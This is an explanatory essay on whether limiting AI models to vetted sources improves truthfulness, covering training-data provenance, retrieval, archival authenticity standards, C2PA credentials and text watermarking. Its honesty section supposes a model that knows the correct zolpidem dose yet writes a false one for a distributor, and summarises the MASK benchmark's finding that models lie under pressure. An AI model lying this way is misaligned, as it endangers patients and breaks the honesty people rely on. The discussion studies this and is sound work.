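# Provenance-controlled inputs: does restricting AI models to vetted sources make them more truthful and honest?

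## What does it mean to control where a model's inputs come from?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Nearly everything it can state about the world comes from text that a person or another program wrote earlier. A text's provenance is its documented origin and what has happened to it since. Provenance control means limiting a model's training data or search results to material whose origin someone has checked. The hope is that better sources will make the model's answers more accurate, and perhaps also make it less likely to deceive.

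Developers don't usually control where a model's data comes from. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) describes developers gathering and bundling data from all over the web without tracking or vetting its original source. When they merge hundreds of datasets into one, they often lose whatever information they had about its origin.

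### Where text gets in

Information reaches a model through pretraining, through fine-tuning, or in context, meaning in the text it is given when it answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) list the same routes in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* that training data changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, while text supplied with a question does not. They add that the weights contain no links to the documents that shaped them.

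Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute published all of its data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. Of these, 76.1% came from web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 13.6% came from academic PDFs, and 0.04% came from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks.

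The team began with 252.6 billion web documents and removed sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, pages of the wrong length, pages that repeated themselves, pages not in English, and a very large number of duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. It then scored those for quality using a classifier trained on examples of high-quality text, such as chatbot conversations and answers on a Reddit explainer forum. None of these steps establishes who wrote a page or whether that person was in a position to know.

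Provenance control at this stage would instead start with an allowlist, a list of the only sources a system may draw on. *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open pretraining dataset, does this in part. It uses an allowlist for governmental and international domains, then adds websites with known permissive licences and any document that carries a suitable licence notice and no restrictive terms. These criteria address copyright. A ministry's website is included because copying it carries little legal risk, and nobody has to judge whether its pages are accurate.

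Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses much less data. It teaches the model to follow instructions, converse, and prefer some answers over others. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of this later training for Olmo 3 at about 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused most of the recipe, describes the data as 2.1 million sample answers to imitate, followed by 150,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. About 302,000 of the sample answers come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and chatbots.

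So anyone checking fine-tuning data has to find out whether a person wrote it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a dataset of public-domain and openly licensed text, includes some question-and-answer sets of the type that developers use for fine-tuning. It includes such a set only if no model generated the text, an audit found an open licence, and the original sources are recognised public-domain ones.

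Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the standard technique for controlling inputs at question time. A search component finds passages relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer from the question and those passages together. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split the December 2018 Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and trained their model with the five or ten best matches for each question. They also showed that replacing the collection with a newer one updates the model's answers without retraining.

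In retrieval, provenance control means deciding what the search component may search. An institution can build a curated corpus, which is a fixed collection of vetted documents, or write an allowlist of websites. With open-web retrieval, by contrast, the model may use any page a search engine returns. Retrieval is by far the easiest of the three places to intervene, because deleting a bad document removes it from every later search. Removing it from the model's weights is harder, and Longpre and colleagues describe current "unlearning" methods as having limited reliability.

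But restricting retrieval doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Lewis and colleagues looked at questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, and on one standard test their model still got 11.8% of them right. They counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy text from a passage, which would have scored zero. It is a problem for an institution that wants every statement to come from its own vetted documents, because the model is drawing on its training instead.

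### One question, several kinds of good answer

Suppose a woman asks a medical chatbot what dose of Ambien tablets, a brand of the sleeping drug zolpidem, she should start on. The current US label, Cosette Pharmaceuticals' *AMBIEN (zolpidem tartrate) tablets* (2025), gives a starting dose of 5 mg for women and 5 or 10 mg for men. A web archive still holds an older version, DailyMed's *ambien (zolpidem tartrate)*, revised in August 2008, which gives 10 mg for adults of either sex. In January 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the manufacturers to lower the dose for women.

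Truthfulness is how far a model's statements are true. "5 mg" is a truthful answer and "10 mg" is not.

Faithfulness is how closely an answer matches its source, and it can conflict with correctness. A model given only the 2008 label is faithful but wrong if it replies "10 mg", and it has to ignore the label to give the correct answer, "5 mg", from its weights. *When Context Misleads* (2026) treats this as a trade-off that the system must settle case by case by weighing the user's request, the retrieved text and the model's memory.

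Faithfulness is also easy to measure badly. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured it by the absence of claims that contradict the supplied text. Systems with retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while a model with no passages scored 0.978 because it had no text to contradict.

Abstention means declining to answer because the sources don't support an answer. If the chatbot's documents don't mention zolpidem and it tells the woman so, it has said nothing false, though she still doesn't know her dose. Designers can ask for this behaviour. For example, the prompt in the biomedical study instructed the model to use only the retrieved passages and to flag insufficient evidence.

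Honesty is how far a model's statements match what it represents as true. A model that learned from old labels that the dose is 10 mg, and reports 10 mg, is honest but mistaken. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) make this distinction testable in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made with the intent that the listener believe it, and an inaccuracy as a false belief. They first put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to state something false, and record its statement. They then identify its belief by asking about the same fact three times in a neutral way and checking that the answers agree, with extra indirect questions for yes-or-no facts.

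Accuracy and honesty do not always improve together. Across 27 models available in early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60).

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty more broadly, as the capacity to state both what the model believes and what is factually accurate. By that definition, the mistaken model above is not honest, and any improvement in its sources would count as an improvement in its honesty. Whether better sources make a model more honest ought to be an empirical question, but this definition would settle it in advance. The narrower definition is hard to apply, because, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes, honesty has no operational definition where researchers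 cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. The neutral-question method works around this by inferring belief from behaviour, which is a reasonable proxy but not a direct measure.

### How the answer goes wrong

There are four routes to a bad answer about the woman's dose, and they call for different repairs.

The source may be false. For example, the search component returns the 2008 label, or a web page that copied it, and the model accurately repeats the 10 mg figure.

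The source may be right and the model may misread it. The notice in which the FDA announced the change, *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (2013), contains the correct figure, but it sits among several incorrect ones:

| Product | Old dose, men and women | New dose, women | New dose, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambien, Edluar, Zolpimist | 10 mg | 5 mg | 5 or 10 mg |
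| Ambien CR (extended release) | 12.5 mg | 6.25 mg | 6.25 or 12.5 mg |

The model's answer to her will be 6.25 mg if it uses the wrong row, or 10 mg if it uses the old column, and it can cite the FDA for the 10 mg figure.

The model may find no relevant source and guess from its weights instead of abstaining. The guess could well be correct. It could also be the older dose, 10 mg, since zolpidem had been on the market for nearly 20 years before the change and plenty of older text presumably gives that dose. A false or unsupported statement presented as fact is usually called a hallucination, and this kind of guess is the typical case.

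Finally, the model may represent the truth and state something else. For example, it might answer "5 mg" whenever anyone asks plainly what dose women should start on, but write "10 mg" in a patient leaflet for a distributor with a warehouse full of 10 mg tablets. The model would then be lying, even though its sources were accurate and it read them correctly.

Provenance control acts directly only on the false source. Its effects on the other problems are indirect and could help or hurt. Vetted documents may be cleaner and contradict one another less, which should reduce misreading, but official documents, including the table above, are often dense. A smaller collection also leaves more questions without any source, so the model may guess more unless it abstains. Better documents at question time do nothing to stop the model from lying at the distributor's request. Control over training data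 might conceivably matter there, because models pick up habits as well as facts from that text, but this needs evidence and does not follow from the idea of provenance control.

### Known, respected, true

Even the direct effect is weaker than it looks, because arguments for provenance control tend to conflate three claims: that a text's origin is known, that the origin is respected, and that the content is true.

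Developers can establish very rigorously where a model's training data came from. The company Gensyn released a small model with its entire pretraining dataset, its code, a saved copy of the model for every 100 training steps, and a tool with which anyone can replay a single step and compare the result bit for bit. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes this design, which is intended to rule out undisclosed data and hidden backdoors and is impressive for that purpose. The training data still includes web pages, however, and replaying a step proves only that the model trained on a given page. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) takes a less strict approach to a similar goal. It gives the size and weight of every source, so that outsiders can rebuild about 99% of the mixture, but the text of one commercially licensed corpus is withheld.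 Both releases document what the models were trained on, but neither shows that the material is accurate.

Standards for individual files make the same distinction. Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits. C2PA, which maintains the standard, writes in its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, that the rules should assess only whether the claims belong to the file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering, and should not judge provenance data "good" or "bad". Archivists also distinguish a record's authenticity from its reliability as a statement of fact.

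A source is respected for its standing, which a drug label has and an anonymous forum post doesn't. Standing is some evidence of truth, often good evidence, and it may be the only kind that is practical to collect for trillions of tokens. But the 2008 Ambien label came from a known, respected source, and a woman who follows it today takes twice the starting dose now recommended for women.

That label was authentic and carefully prepared. The FDA explains in its *Questions and Answers* on the change that data from clinical trials and driving simulations had only recently allowed it to see the risk clearly. Roughly eight hours after a 10 mg dose, about 15% of women and 3% of men had more than 50 nanograms of the drug per millilitre of blood, which is around the level that impairs driving. Women presumably cleared the drug just as slowly in 2008, so a forum post from that year advising them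 to start on 5 mg would have been good advice, even though it would have failed any check of where it came from.

The main question is whether admitting only checked sources makes a model's answers more truthful in practice, and whether it makes the model more honest. The restriction is expected to reduce coverage (the share of questions the permitted sources can answer), freshness (how up to date they are) and the range of views. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, describe the loss of coverage as a "coverage-trust trade-off". A chatbot confined to official drug labels would never repeat the forum's worse advice, but it would have nothing on a drug approved last week until somebody added the label. If its editors had stopped updating the collection in 2008, it would still be telling women to take 10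 mg. It would also have little on doctors who think a label is mistaken.

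## What do archives require before they call a record authentic?

Archivists call a record authentic if it is what it claims to be and nobody has tampered with or corrupted it. An archivist could therefore call the 2008 Ambien label authentic without having any opinion about zolpidem. Archivists worked out how to establish authenticity long before anyone needed training data, and a developer who wants to know where a document came from faces much the same problem.

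### From custody to metadata

The systematic study of authenticity goes back to forged charters. In 1681 the French monk Jean Mabillon published methods for telling genuine medieval documents from fakes by features such as script and seals. Archivists later paid more attention to where a document had been. Under the nineteenth-century principle of respect des fonds, an archive keeps all the records of one person or organisation (the fonds) together instead of re-sorting them by subject, because a record's place among the others is evidence of what it is. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026) cites this principle as an early basis for judging authenticity. It also quotes the English archivist Hilary Jenkinson, who wrote in a 1937 manual that archives are "free from the suspicion of having been tampered with" because of their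 history. That history is the chain of custody, the documented sequence of people and institutions that have held a record.

Custody alone is weaker evidence of authenticity for digital files than for paper records, because saving, opening or converting a file produces a new copy, and copying may change something without leaving a visible mark. *The Authenticity of Electronic Records*, by Duranti and Blanchette, describes InterPARES, a research project that began in 1999 to find out how to preserve authentic digital records permanently.

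InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) divides authenticity into identity and integrity. A record's identity consists of the attributes that distinguish it from every other record. It has integrity if it is complete and uncorrupted in all essential respects. The organisation that creates a record should link the following information to it so firmly that nobody can separate them:

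| | Attribute | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | People | The author, who had the authority to issue the record; the writer, who composed it; the originator, whose electronic address it came from; the addressee |
| | Matter | The action or business that the record belongs to |
| | Dates | When somebody compiled, sent, received and filed it |
| | Archival bond | A file code or similar link to the other records of the same activity |
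| | Attachments | Whether there are any |
| Integrity | Handling office | The office that dealt with the matter |
| | Office of primary responsibility | The office that keeps the official version |
| | Annotations | Anything people added after the record was complete |
| | Technical modifications | Changes to the file or to the software that reproduces it |

InterPARES considers a record to have integrity if the message it was meant to communicate is unaltered, even if some of its bits have changed. What has to be preserved depends on the record. A copy of an email can be authentic with only its text, names and date, but a copy of a map has to keep its colours and layout. The FDA's table of zolpidem doses also needs its layout. Software that extracted every word but lost the columns would destroy the table's integrity, because a reader could no longer tell which dose was for women.

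This metadata is the first of eight requirements that support what InterPARES calls a presumption of authenticity. The rest concern how the office that created the records manages them, such as who may alter or destroy them, how the office guards against loss and obsolete technology, and which of several copies is the official one. The more requirements the office meets, the stronger the presumption. If the presumption is too weak, the archivist has to verify the record directly, for example by comparing it with backup tapes, mail registers or audit trails.

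The rules are stricter once the archive takes over. It must meet all of a second set of requirements before it can attest that its copies are authentic. These include unbroken custody and documentation of how it made each copy. InterPARES calls the whole system of controls, from a record's creation to its use, the chain of preservation.

### A forged memo and a mistaken one

Authenticity is only one part of a record's trustworthiness. Another is reliability, which a definition in the terminology database of InterPARES Trust, a later phase of the project, describes as the record's trustworthiness as a statement of fact. Reliability depends on the author's competence, the record's completeness and the controls on its creation. A third part is accuracy, which Duranti (2007), the project's director, defines as the exactness and correctness of the content.

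A record gets its reliability when somebody makes it, and Duranti argues in *Reliability and Authenticity* that proving its authenticity later cannot make it more reliable. If an office has no rules for how its staff write emails, sealing or time-stamping an email gives the office an authentic record that it still can't treat as fact. A copy can even be more reliable than its original. Officials in Roman towns transcribed private agreements into public registers, and the transcripts were more reliable because the public procedure was stricter.

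Suppose an archivist has to assess two memos about lead in the water from a city pump. Both are dated 3 March 2009 and carry the name of the city's water chemist. The true lead concentration that day was 41 micrograms per litre.

The first memo gives the figure as 41. A resident who was suing the city forged it in 2015 to show that officials had known about the lead. It names an author and an addressee, so it would pass a quick check. But a real memo would have a file code linking it to the order for the water sample and to whatever the city did next, and the code on this one belongs to a different file. The register of outgoing mail for March 2009 has no entry for it, the backup tapes from that year don't contain it, and the audit trail shows that it entered the system in 2015. Although the figure is right, the archivist rejects the memo on identity because its real author and date aren't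 the ones written on it.

The second memo gives 14 because the chemist, who wrote it on the day, swapped the digits. Its file code fits, the register lists it and the backup matches, so it passes on both identity and integrity. It also does well on record reliability, since a competent official signed it, dated it and sent it through the records office. Only the number is wrong, and no check on the memo's origin would reveal that. A stricter procedure in 2009 might have caught the error. Duranti mentions rules that make different people record the same facts, and a second chemist's reading would have differed from the first, but an archive can't add that control afterwards.

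A model with access only to the genuine memo would wrongly tell a resident that the water had contained 14 micrograms of lead, and it would cite an authentic source. A model with access only to the forgery would give the correct figure. This doesn't justify admitting forgeries, because anyone who asked what the chemist had reported in 2009 would get the right answer from the genuine memo and the wrong one from the forgery. Authenticity is the right test for questions about who stated what and when, but it is only indirect evidence of how much lead was in the water.

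Archivists openly acknowledge that authenticity doesn't establish truth. In a February 2026 white paper, Murray and Sternfeld write that people who trust a source to be authentic shouldn't assume on that basis that its content is true, and they leave the question of truth to researchers and subject experts. The Library of Congress announced the paper on its blog and leads the group that produced it, C2PA for G+LAM (government plus libraries, archives and museums), which studies how such institutions might use signed file histories.

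*New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) introduces the group and some of the questions it has collected. One is how the C2PA standard could help "certify" that the copies an archive puts online are accurate and complete. Accurate here means that the copy agrees with the record, so a copy of the chemist's memo that reproduced the figure 14 would be accurate.

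Still, authenticity has some bearing on truth. Duranti writes that literate societies generally presume a document truthful if it is both reliable and authentic. That seems sensible, since most chemists copy most numbers correctly. But a provenance check that establishes only where a file came from, and that nobody has altered it, doesn't establish reliability, which concerns whether the author was competent and worked under any controls.

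### What the standards require

ISO 15489, a records management standard, deals more directly than the other main archival standards with how people make records. The 2016 edition of its first part lists four characteristics of an authoritative record: authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. For reliability, it recommends that people with direct knowledge of the facts, or a system in routine use, create the record at the time of the event or soon afterwards.

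The other standards mostly apply once the record exists. ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), the third edition of ISO 14721, replaces the 2012 edition and sets out a reference model for archives, the Open Archival Information System (OAIS). The model covers an archive's staff and procedures as well as its computers. Dublin Core's *Open Archival Information System* summarises the model's three kinds of package, which are what a depositor submits, what the archive stores, and what a user receives. The archive stores each item with information on its provenance, context, identifiers, access rights and fixity (evidence that it hasn't changed). In the definition that InterPARES Trust reproduces from the model, authenticity is the degree to which a person or system regards an object as what it purports to be, on the basis of evidence.

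PREMIS, a data dictionary that grew out of a 2003–2005 working group, defines fields for recording such a history. If a technician adjusts the colours of a scan, the archive records an event with a type, a date, an outcome and a link to the person or software responsible. It also stores a checksum, a short value that a program computes from the file's contents. If the program later computes a different value, the file has changed.

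Auditors can then check an archive against ISO 16363, whose second edition is ISO's *Audit and Certification of Trustworthy Digital Repositories* (2025). CCSDS, a committee of space agencies, published the same requirements a few months earlier in its own *Audit and Certification of Trustworthy Digital Repositories* (2024). An archive must have ways to verify who supplied its material, so that it doesn't preserve a false provenance. It must also check every submission for "completeness and correctness". This may mean confirming that a file labelled as a TIFF image is one, or having a person confirm that a picture matches its description. The check doesn't cover whether a deposited statement is true. An archive could pass the audit with the chemist's memo in its collection, and it should, because preserving mistaken records is part of its job.

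### At the scale of a training corpus

Archivists normally assess records one creator at a time, which nobody could do for the billions of web pages used to train a model like Olmo 3.

Basic integrity checks scale well, since a computer can calculate checksums for any number of files, but more elaborate checks may not. Murray and Sternfeld describe ARCHANGEL, a British trial from 2017 to 2019 that stored the digital signatures of archival files on a blockchain, a ledger that several institutions hold jointly. Its video test could cover only 256 minutes of material, and every participating institution would need staff to maintain the system.

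Identity is much harder to establish. According to the CCSDS text, an archive that harvests web pages can't impose conditions on the people who wrote them. It can preserve details of the exchange with the web server and record why it captured the site. Those records are good evidence that a certain address returned a certain text on a certain day, but they don't establish who wrote it. Most web pages also have no addressee, file code or responsible office to record. Even in organisations with formal record-keeping, InterPARES case studies found that many electronic systems had never captured attributes such as the archival bond.

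Metadata also has to stay attached to its record. Merging datasets often breaks the firm connection that InterPARES requires, and training breaks it in any case. Murray and Sternfeld describe a similar loss on the web, where platforms strip metadata from files, so people who see a copy elsewhere can't see provenance that is accurate inside the archive. FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), draft guidance from a group of US federal agencies, says that stripped metadata isn't a sign of forgery in files that have passed through social media or been captured in a screenshot. A developer who admitted only files with intact provenance data would therefore discard a lot of genuine material.

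Vouching for records in bulk is probably the archival practice that scales best. InterPARES treats an archive's description of a whole fonds as a collective attestation of the records in it, as distinct from a certificate for each one. A developer who admits everything from a court's register, or from a regulator's database of drug labels, does something similar. The developer can also judge, at least roughly, how reliable the records are, because the documents in such a series come from the same kind of official following the same procedure. But admitting the whole series also admits records with errors such as swapped digits.

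Digitised library collections are a favourable case for authentication because libraries know how they acquired their books, and their catalogues usually give an author, a title and a date. Harvard's library, for example, has released the text of nearly a million public-domain books as training data. But the model trains on text that software has read off scanned pages, so the integrity of that text depends on the software. The books are also old, and an authentic book can contain outdated claims, such as a Victorian medical textbook's advice to treat patients with mercury.

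Some developers train models only on historical text written before a cut-off date. This method depends entirely on the dates being right, and the developers report that later knowledge leaks in through misdated documents. For example, a catalogue might list a novel under the year it was first published when the scanned copy was a reprint with an introduction written decades later. If one book in a thousand had the wrong date, a collection of a million would contain a thousand misdated books.

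Models trained only on texts from before a cutoff date offer a rare chance to see the effects of bad metadata. If a model that should know nothing about events after 1900 describes the First World War, its developers know that something is wrong with the dates. They may see no comparable sign in the model's answers if the catalogue names the wrong author or the author was incompetent.

### Recording what the AI did

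AI tools also process the records themselves, for instance by transcribing scans or writing catalogue descriptions. Archivists call the documentation of this processing paradata. *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives* (Duranti, 2025) gives the current InterPARES working definition, which covers the tools and procedures used to create or process information, how those tools operated, and who used them. Paradata is distinct from metadata, which helps people find, display and analyse a record.

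Paradata can be technical, such as the model's version, training data, test results and logs, or organisational, such as the AI policy, staff training and impact assessments. If a transcription model misread a handwritten 41 as 47, an archivist could use the paradata to find out which version made the error, how well it had performed in tests, and which other documents it had transcribed.

FADGI's August 2026 draft suggests recording how much AI was involved. An image is AI-assisted if software corrected its exposure, AI-modified if software filled in a damaged part, and AI-generated if a model produced it from a prompt. Institutions at the highest of the draft's four levels should also distinguish between information they have verified, assertions by an identified source, and information that nobody can independently verify. Labels like these would make most training sets more useful, but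 someone would have to add them.

AI-generated text may have no author in the archival sense, and labelling it doesn't solve that problem. InterPARES defines an author as a person or legal body with the authority to issue a record, and Duranti notes that AI systems don't qualify under existing frameworks. A report drafted by a model can still have an author if an organisation issues it and takes responsibility for it. But if a model posts text to the web and nobody takes responsibility for it, there is no author whose competence an archivist could assess. Digital forensics allows a computer-generated document to be judged reliable because the software that produced it is reliable, an alternative that InterPARES Trust also records. That works for a payroll program, but it would be circular for a language model, because developers vet training data to make language models reliable in the first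 place.

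## What can Content Credentials prove about a file?

Content Credentials are meant to store a file's history in the file itself, so that a stranger can check it without asking an archive whose staff know where the file has been. A credential that passes every check proves that the holder of a particular certificate signed this exact file, together with some statements about its history. This is useful for photographs but matters less for the text that language models read, because the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) only extended its standard to plain text documents in January 2026.

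### Hashes, keys and certificates

Content Credentials rely on hashes, which work much like the checksums that archives store. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any length. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so a change to a single letter is obvious.

A forger who altered the file could also replace the hash, which digital signatures are designed to prevent. The signer has a secret private key and a linked public key that is available to everyone. Both keys are very large numbers. Software computes a signature from the private key and the hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that hash. Without the private key, the forger can't produce a signature that matches the altered file.

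The reader still has to know whose key it is. A certificate authority checks the key holder's identity, then issues a certificate that links the public key to the holder's name. Web browsers use the same system to confirm that they have reached a bank's real website. In its white paper on Content Credentials, C2PA (2025) describes a "chain of trust" from each certificate up through a hierarchy of certificate authorities.

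### Inside a manifest

C2PA calls the package of signed information a manifest. Suppose the FDA had its own certificate and published its 2013 notice on zolpidem doses as a signed PDF. Its software would build the manifest like this:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as when the FDA created it and with what program.
2. It computes a hash of the PDF, leaving out the space reserved for the manifest, and stores the hash as another assertion. This ties the manifest to this PDF and no other.
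3. It writes the claim, which lists all the assertions with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with the FDA's private key and attaches the certificate. A separate service can add a signed time-stamp.

One signature covers all of it. If somebody changed a dose in the PDF, the file would no longer match the hash in the assertion. If they updated that hash as well, the assertion would no longer match the claim, and if they updated the claim, the signature would no longer be valid.

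When a newspaper crops the notice using software that supports the standard, the software adds a second manifest with its own signature and keeps the FDA's manifest as an "ingredient". A file can build up a long history this way.

The signer doesn't have to be the author, and the certificate often belongs to the company that made the camera or the program. Anthropic explains in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that when its model Claude produces an image file, the credential records only that Claude made or processed it. An optional extension can add a person's name. Archivists treat the author, the writer and the sender of a record as separate facts, and a basic credential may give none of them.

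Anyone can also make their own certificate and use it to produce a mathematically valid signature, as SoftwareSeni's *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* points out. C2PA therefore publishes a trust list of the certificate authorities it accepts. The official list dates from version 2.0 of the specification, in January 2024. An older interim list continued alongside it until C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026.

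The official list is now part of a conformance programme that C2PA launched in late 2025. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, the programme tests whether software and devices create, sign and read manifests correctly. It doesn't test whether the people who use them write true captions.

### What a verifier reports

A verifier is a program that reads the manifest and checks it. The specification from C2PA sets out the order. The verifier finds the newest manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. After that it checks the assertions, any ingredients, and finally the content of the file. For the FDA's notice, the results might look like this:

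| What happened to the notice | What the verifier finds | What it can report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | The signature is valid, the hashes match, and the certificate leads back to the trust list | The FDA signed this file, and it hasn't changed since |
| Somebody changed "5 mg" to "10 mg" after signing | The file's hash differs from the one in the manifest | The file doesn't match its credentials |
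| A newspaper cropped it in C2PA software | A newer valid manifest lists the crop and contains the FDA's manifest | Who signed each version, and what edits the software recorded |
| Somebody took a screenshot | There is no manifest | No credentials |
| A stranger invented a notice and signed it | The signature and hashes are valid, but the certificate isn't on the trust list | An intact file from an unrecognised signer |

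A forger could avoid the mismatch in the second row by deleting the manifest. The altered notice would then look like nearly all other PDFs, which have no credentials. So the FDA's signature would protect readers only if they knew to expect it and became suspicious when it was missing.

They would also have to be suspicious of many genuine files, since a manifest is as easy to lose as other metadata. Even converting or re-saving a file can remove it, as Anthropic warns on its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. C2PA lets publishers keep manifests in an online repository, so a verifier might recover a lost one, but only with some way to match the file to its entry.

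Like an archive's authentication, a valid credential doesn't rule out mistakes. If the FDA signed a table containing a misprint, the table would still verify. Most of the standard's practical value is probably that a signature establishes who is responsible for an error and lets readers who already have good reason to trust the signer extend that trust to copies found elsewhere.

### Cameras, governments and AI images

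Content Credentials have mostly been adopted for images. OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to pictures from its DALL-E 3 image generator in 2024. Sony's cameras sign photographs as they take them, but as of December 2026, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* does not cover video.

Government Communications (2026), part of the UK Cabinet Office, announced on 6 October that it would run a small trial of Content Credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks. Journalists, fact-checkers and members of the public can put a file into a free tool to see whether it came from an official channel and whether anyone edited it or used AI to make it. The trial is meant to show which material is genuine, and it can't do much about a fake government video that has no credentials.

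Kodera (2026), reporting for the Japanese news site ITmedia from a Tokyo summit on media provenance, writes that people first hoped C2PA would expose fakes. Its role is shifting to proving that real footage is real, now that AI can produce video nobody can tell apart from it. Ukraine's public broadcaster was one of the examples at the summit.

Signing cameras can be fooled. If someone finds a way to make a camera sign a picture it didn't take, that picture will pass every check until the issuer revokes the certificate. According to imgkey, an anonymous reference site, Nikon's entries on the trust list were temporarily restricted during a 2025 incident involving its Z6 III, though the site is weak evidence for the details. A forger can also photograph a screen that shows a fake. To catch this, Sony checks whether the camera had a three-dimensional subject in front of it.

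Some security researchers think the standard isn't ready for serious use. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026) calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures, which are some of the uses people most want it for.

### Signed text

Language models read mostly text, which the standard was late to support. C2PA's implementation guidance says that text can't hold a manifest and suggests storing the manifest separately. Version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) dated 5 January 2026, changed this by adding support for plain text documents. imgkey's *Specifications index* lists version 2.4 as the current version as of May 2026.

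Version 2.4 has three ways to put a manifest into text, according to the documentation of a software library, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. On a web page, the manifest goes into the page's code or behind a link. In a program or a Markdown file, it goes into a comment, which the computer ignores. In unformatted text, the software encodes the manifest as invisible characters, which stay with the text when somebody copies and pastes it.

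This arrangement works poorly for training data. Developers normally extract the readable words from a web page and discard the code and comments, which would remove the manifest. Many also standardize unusual characters, and even replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones changes the hash. A developer who wanted to use credentials would have to verify each page before cleaning it and record the result.

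The training sets described earlier don't select text by its signatures. Olmo 3 and MixtureVitae both came out in 2025, before the specification covered plain text documents, so their developers could hardly have used them. Any effect of the standard on language models' inputs is still hypothetical.

They could, for instance, build a search tool that accepts any page with a valid signature from the FDA, wherever the page is hosted. An ordinary allowlist can already confirm a page's source if the tool fetches it from the FDA's own website over a secure connection. A signature would also let the tool accept a copy on a pharmacy's website or in a web archive, and reject a copy that somebody had changed. It wouldn't show whether a newer notice had replaced the signed one.

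### Europe's marking rules

Hardly anyone has to sign human writing, but Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's page on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code that helps companies meet the requirement. The code had about 190 signatories by the time Anthropic described it in August.

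Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), the independent experts who led the drafting of the code, generally ask for two marks on images, audio and video. The first is signed metadata, and the second is a watermark, a pattern hidden in the content itself that should survive if the metadata is lost. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, notes that it is the only technology that fits the description of the signed metadata.

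For ordinary text, the code calls for only a watermark, because its drafters reasoned that such text can't carry metadata. Strictly speaking it can, since C2PA can encode metadata as invisible characters, but a one-line program can delete them, so the drafters' decision seems reasonable. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, is exempt. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises remarks by Bontcheva that watermarking harms quality only in texts shorter than that.

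A text watermark is hidden in the model's choice of words. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about cold weather could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and a model normally picks between such words at random. With watermarking, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. The result still looks random to a reader, but someone with the key can check how often the words match what the key would have picked.

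If every choice were between two equally likely words, text by a human writer would agree with the key about half the time, and it would agree on 20 choices out of 20 only about once in a million. Real choices are less even, so detectors need more text. A choice provides no evidence when only one word is correct. Anthropic mentions the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where the second word has to be "Mathematica". The same is true of most computer code and of the number in a sentence about a drug dose.

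*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's published figures for its own method. When set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

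Earlier research was more encouraging about long documents. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) found that after people had thoroughly paraphrased a watermarked text, a detector could still identify it from 800 tokens on average, even when set to wrongly flag just one unwatermarked text in 100,000. This suggests that an edited essay may still be detectable even if an edited paragraph isn't. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because the methods and tests were different.

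### Watermarks as a filter for training data

A developer who wanted only human writing in a training set could run a detector over a web crawl and delete whatever it flagged. Suppose the crawl has a million pages of 400 tokens each, models wrote 300,000 of them, and 100,000 of those carry OpenAI's watermark. If the psychology figures held for every page, OpenAI's detector would remove 95,000 of the marked pages and 1% of everything else, including 7,000 pages that people wrote. The machine-written share would fall from 30% to about 23%.

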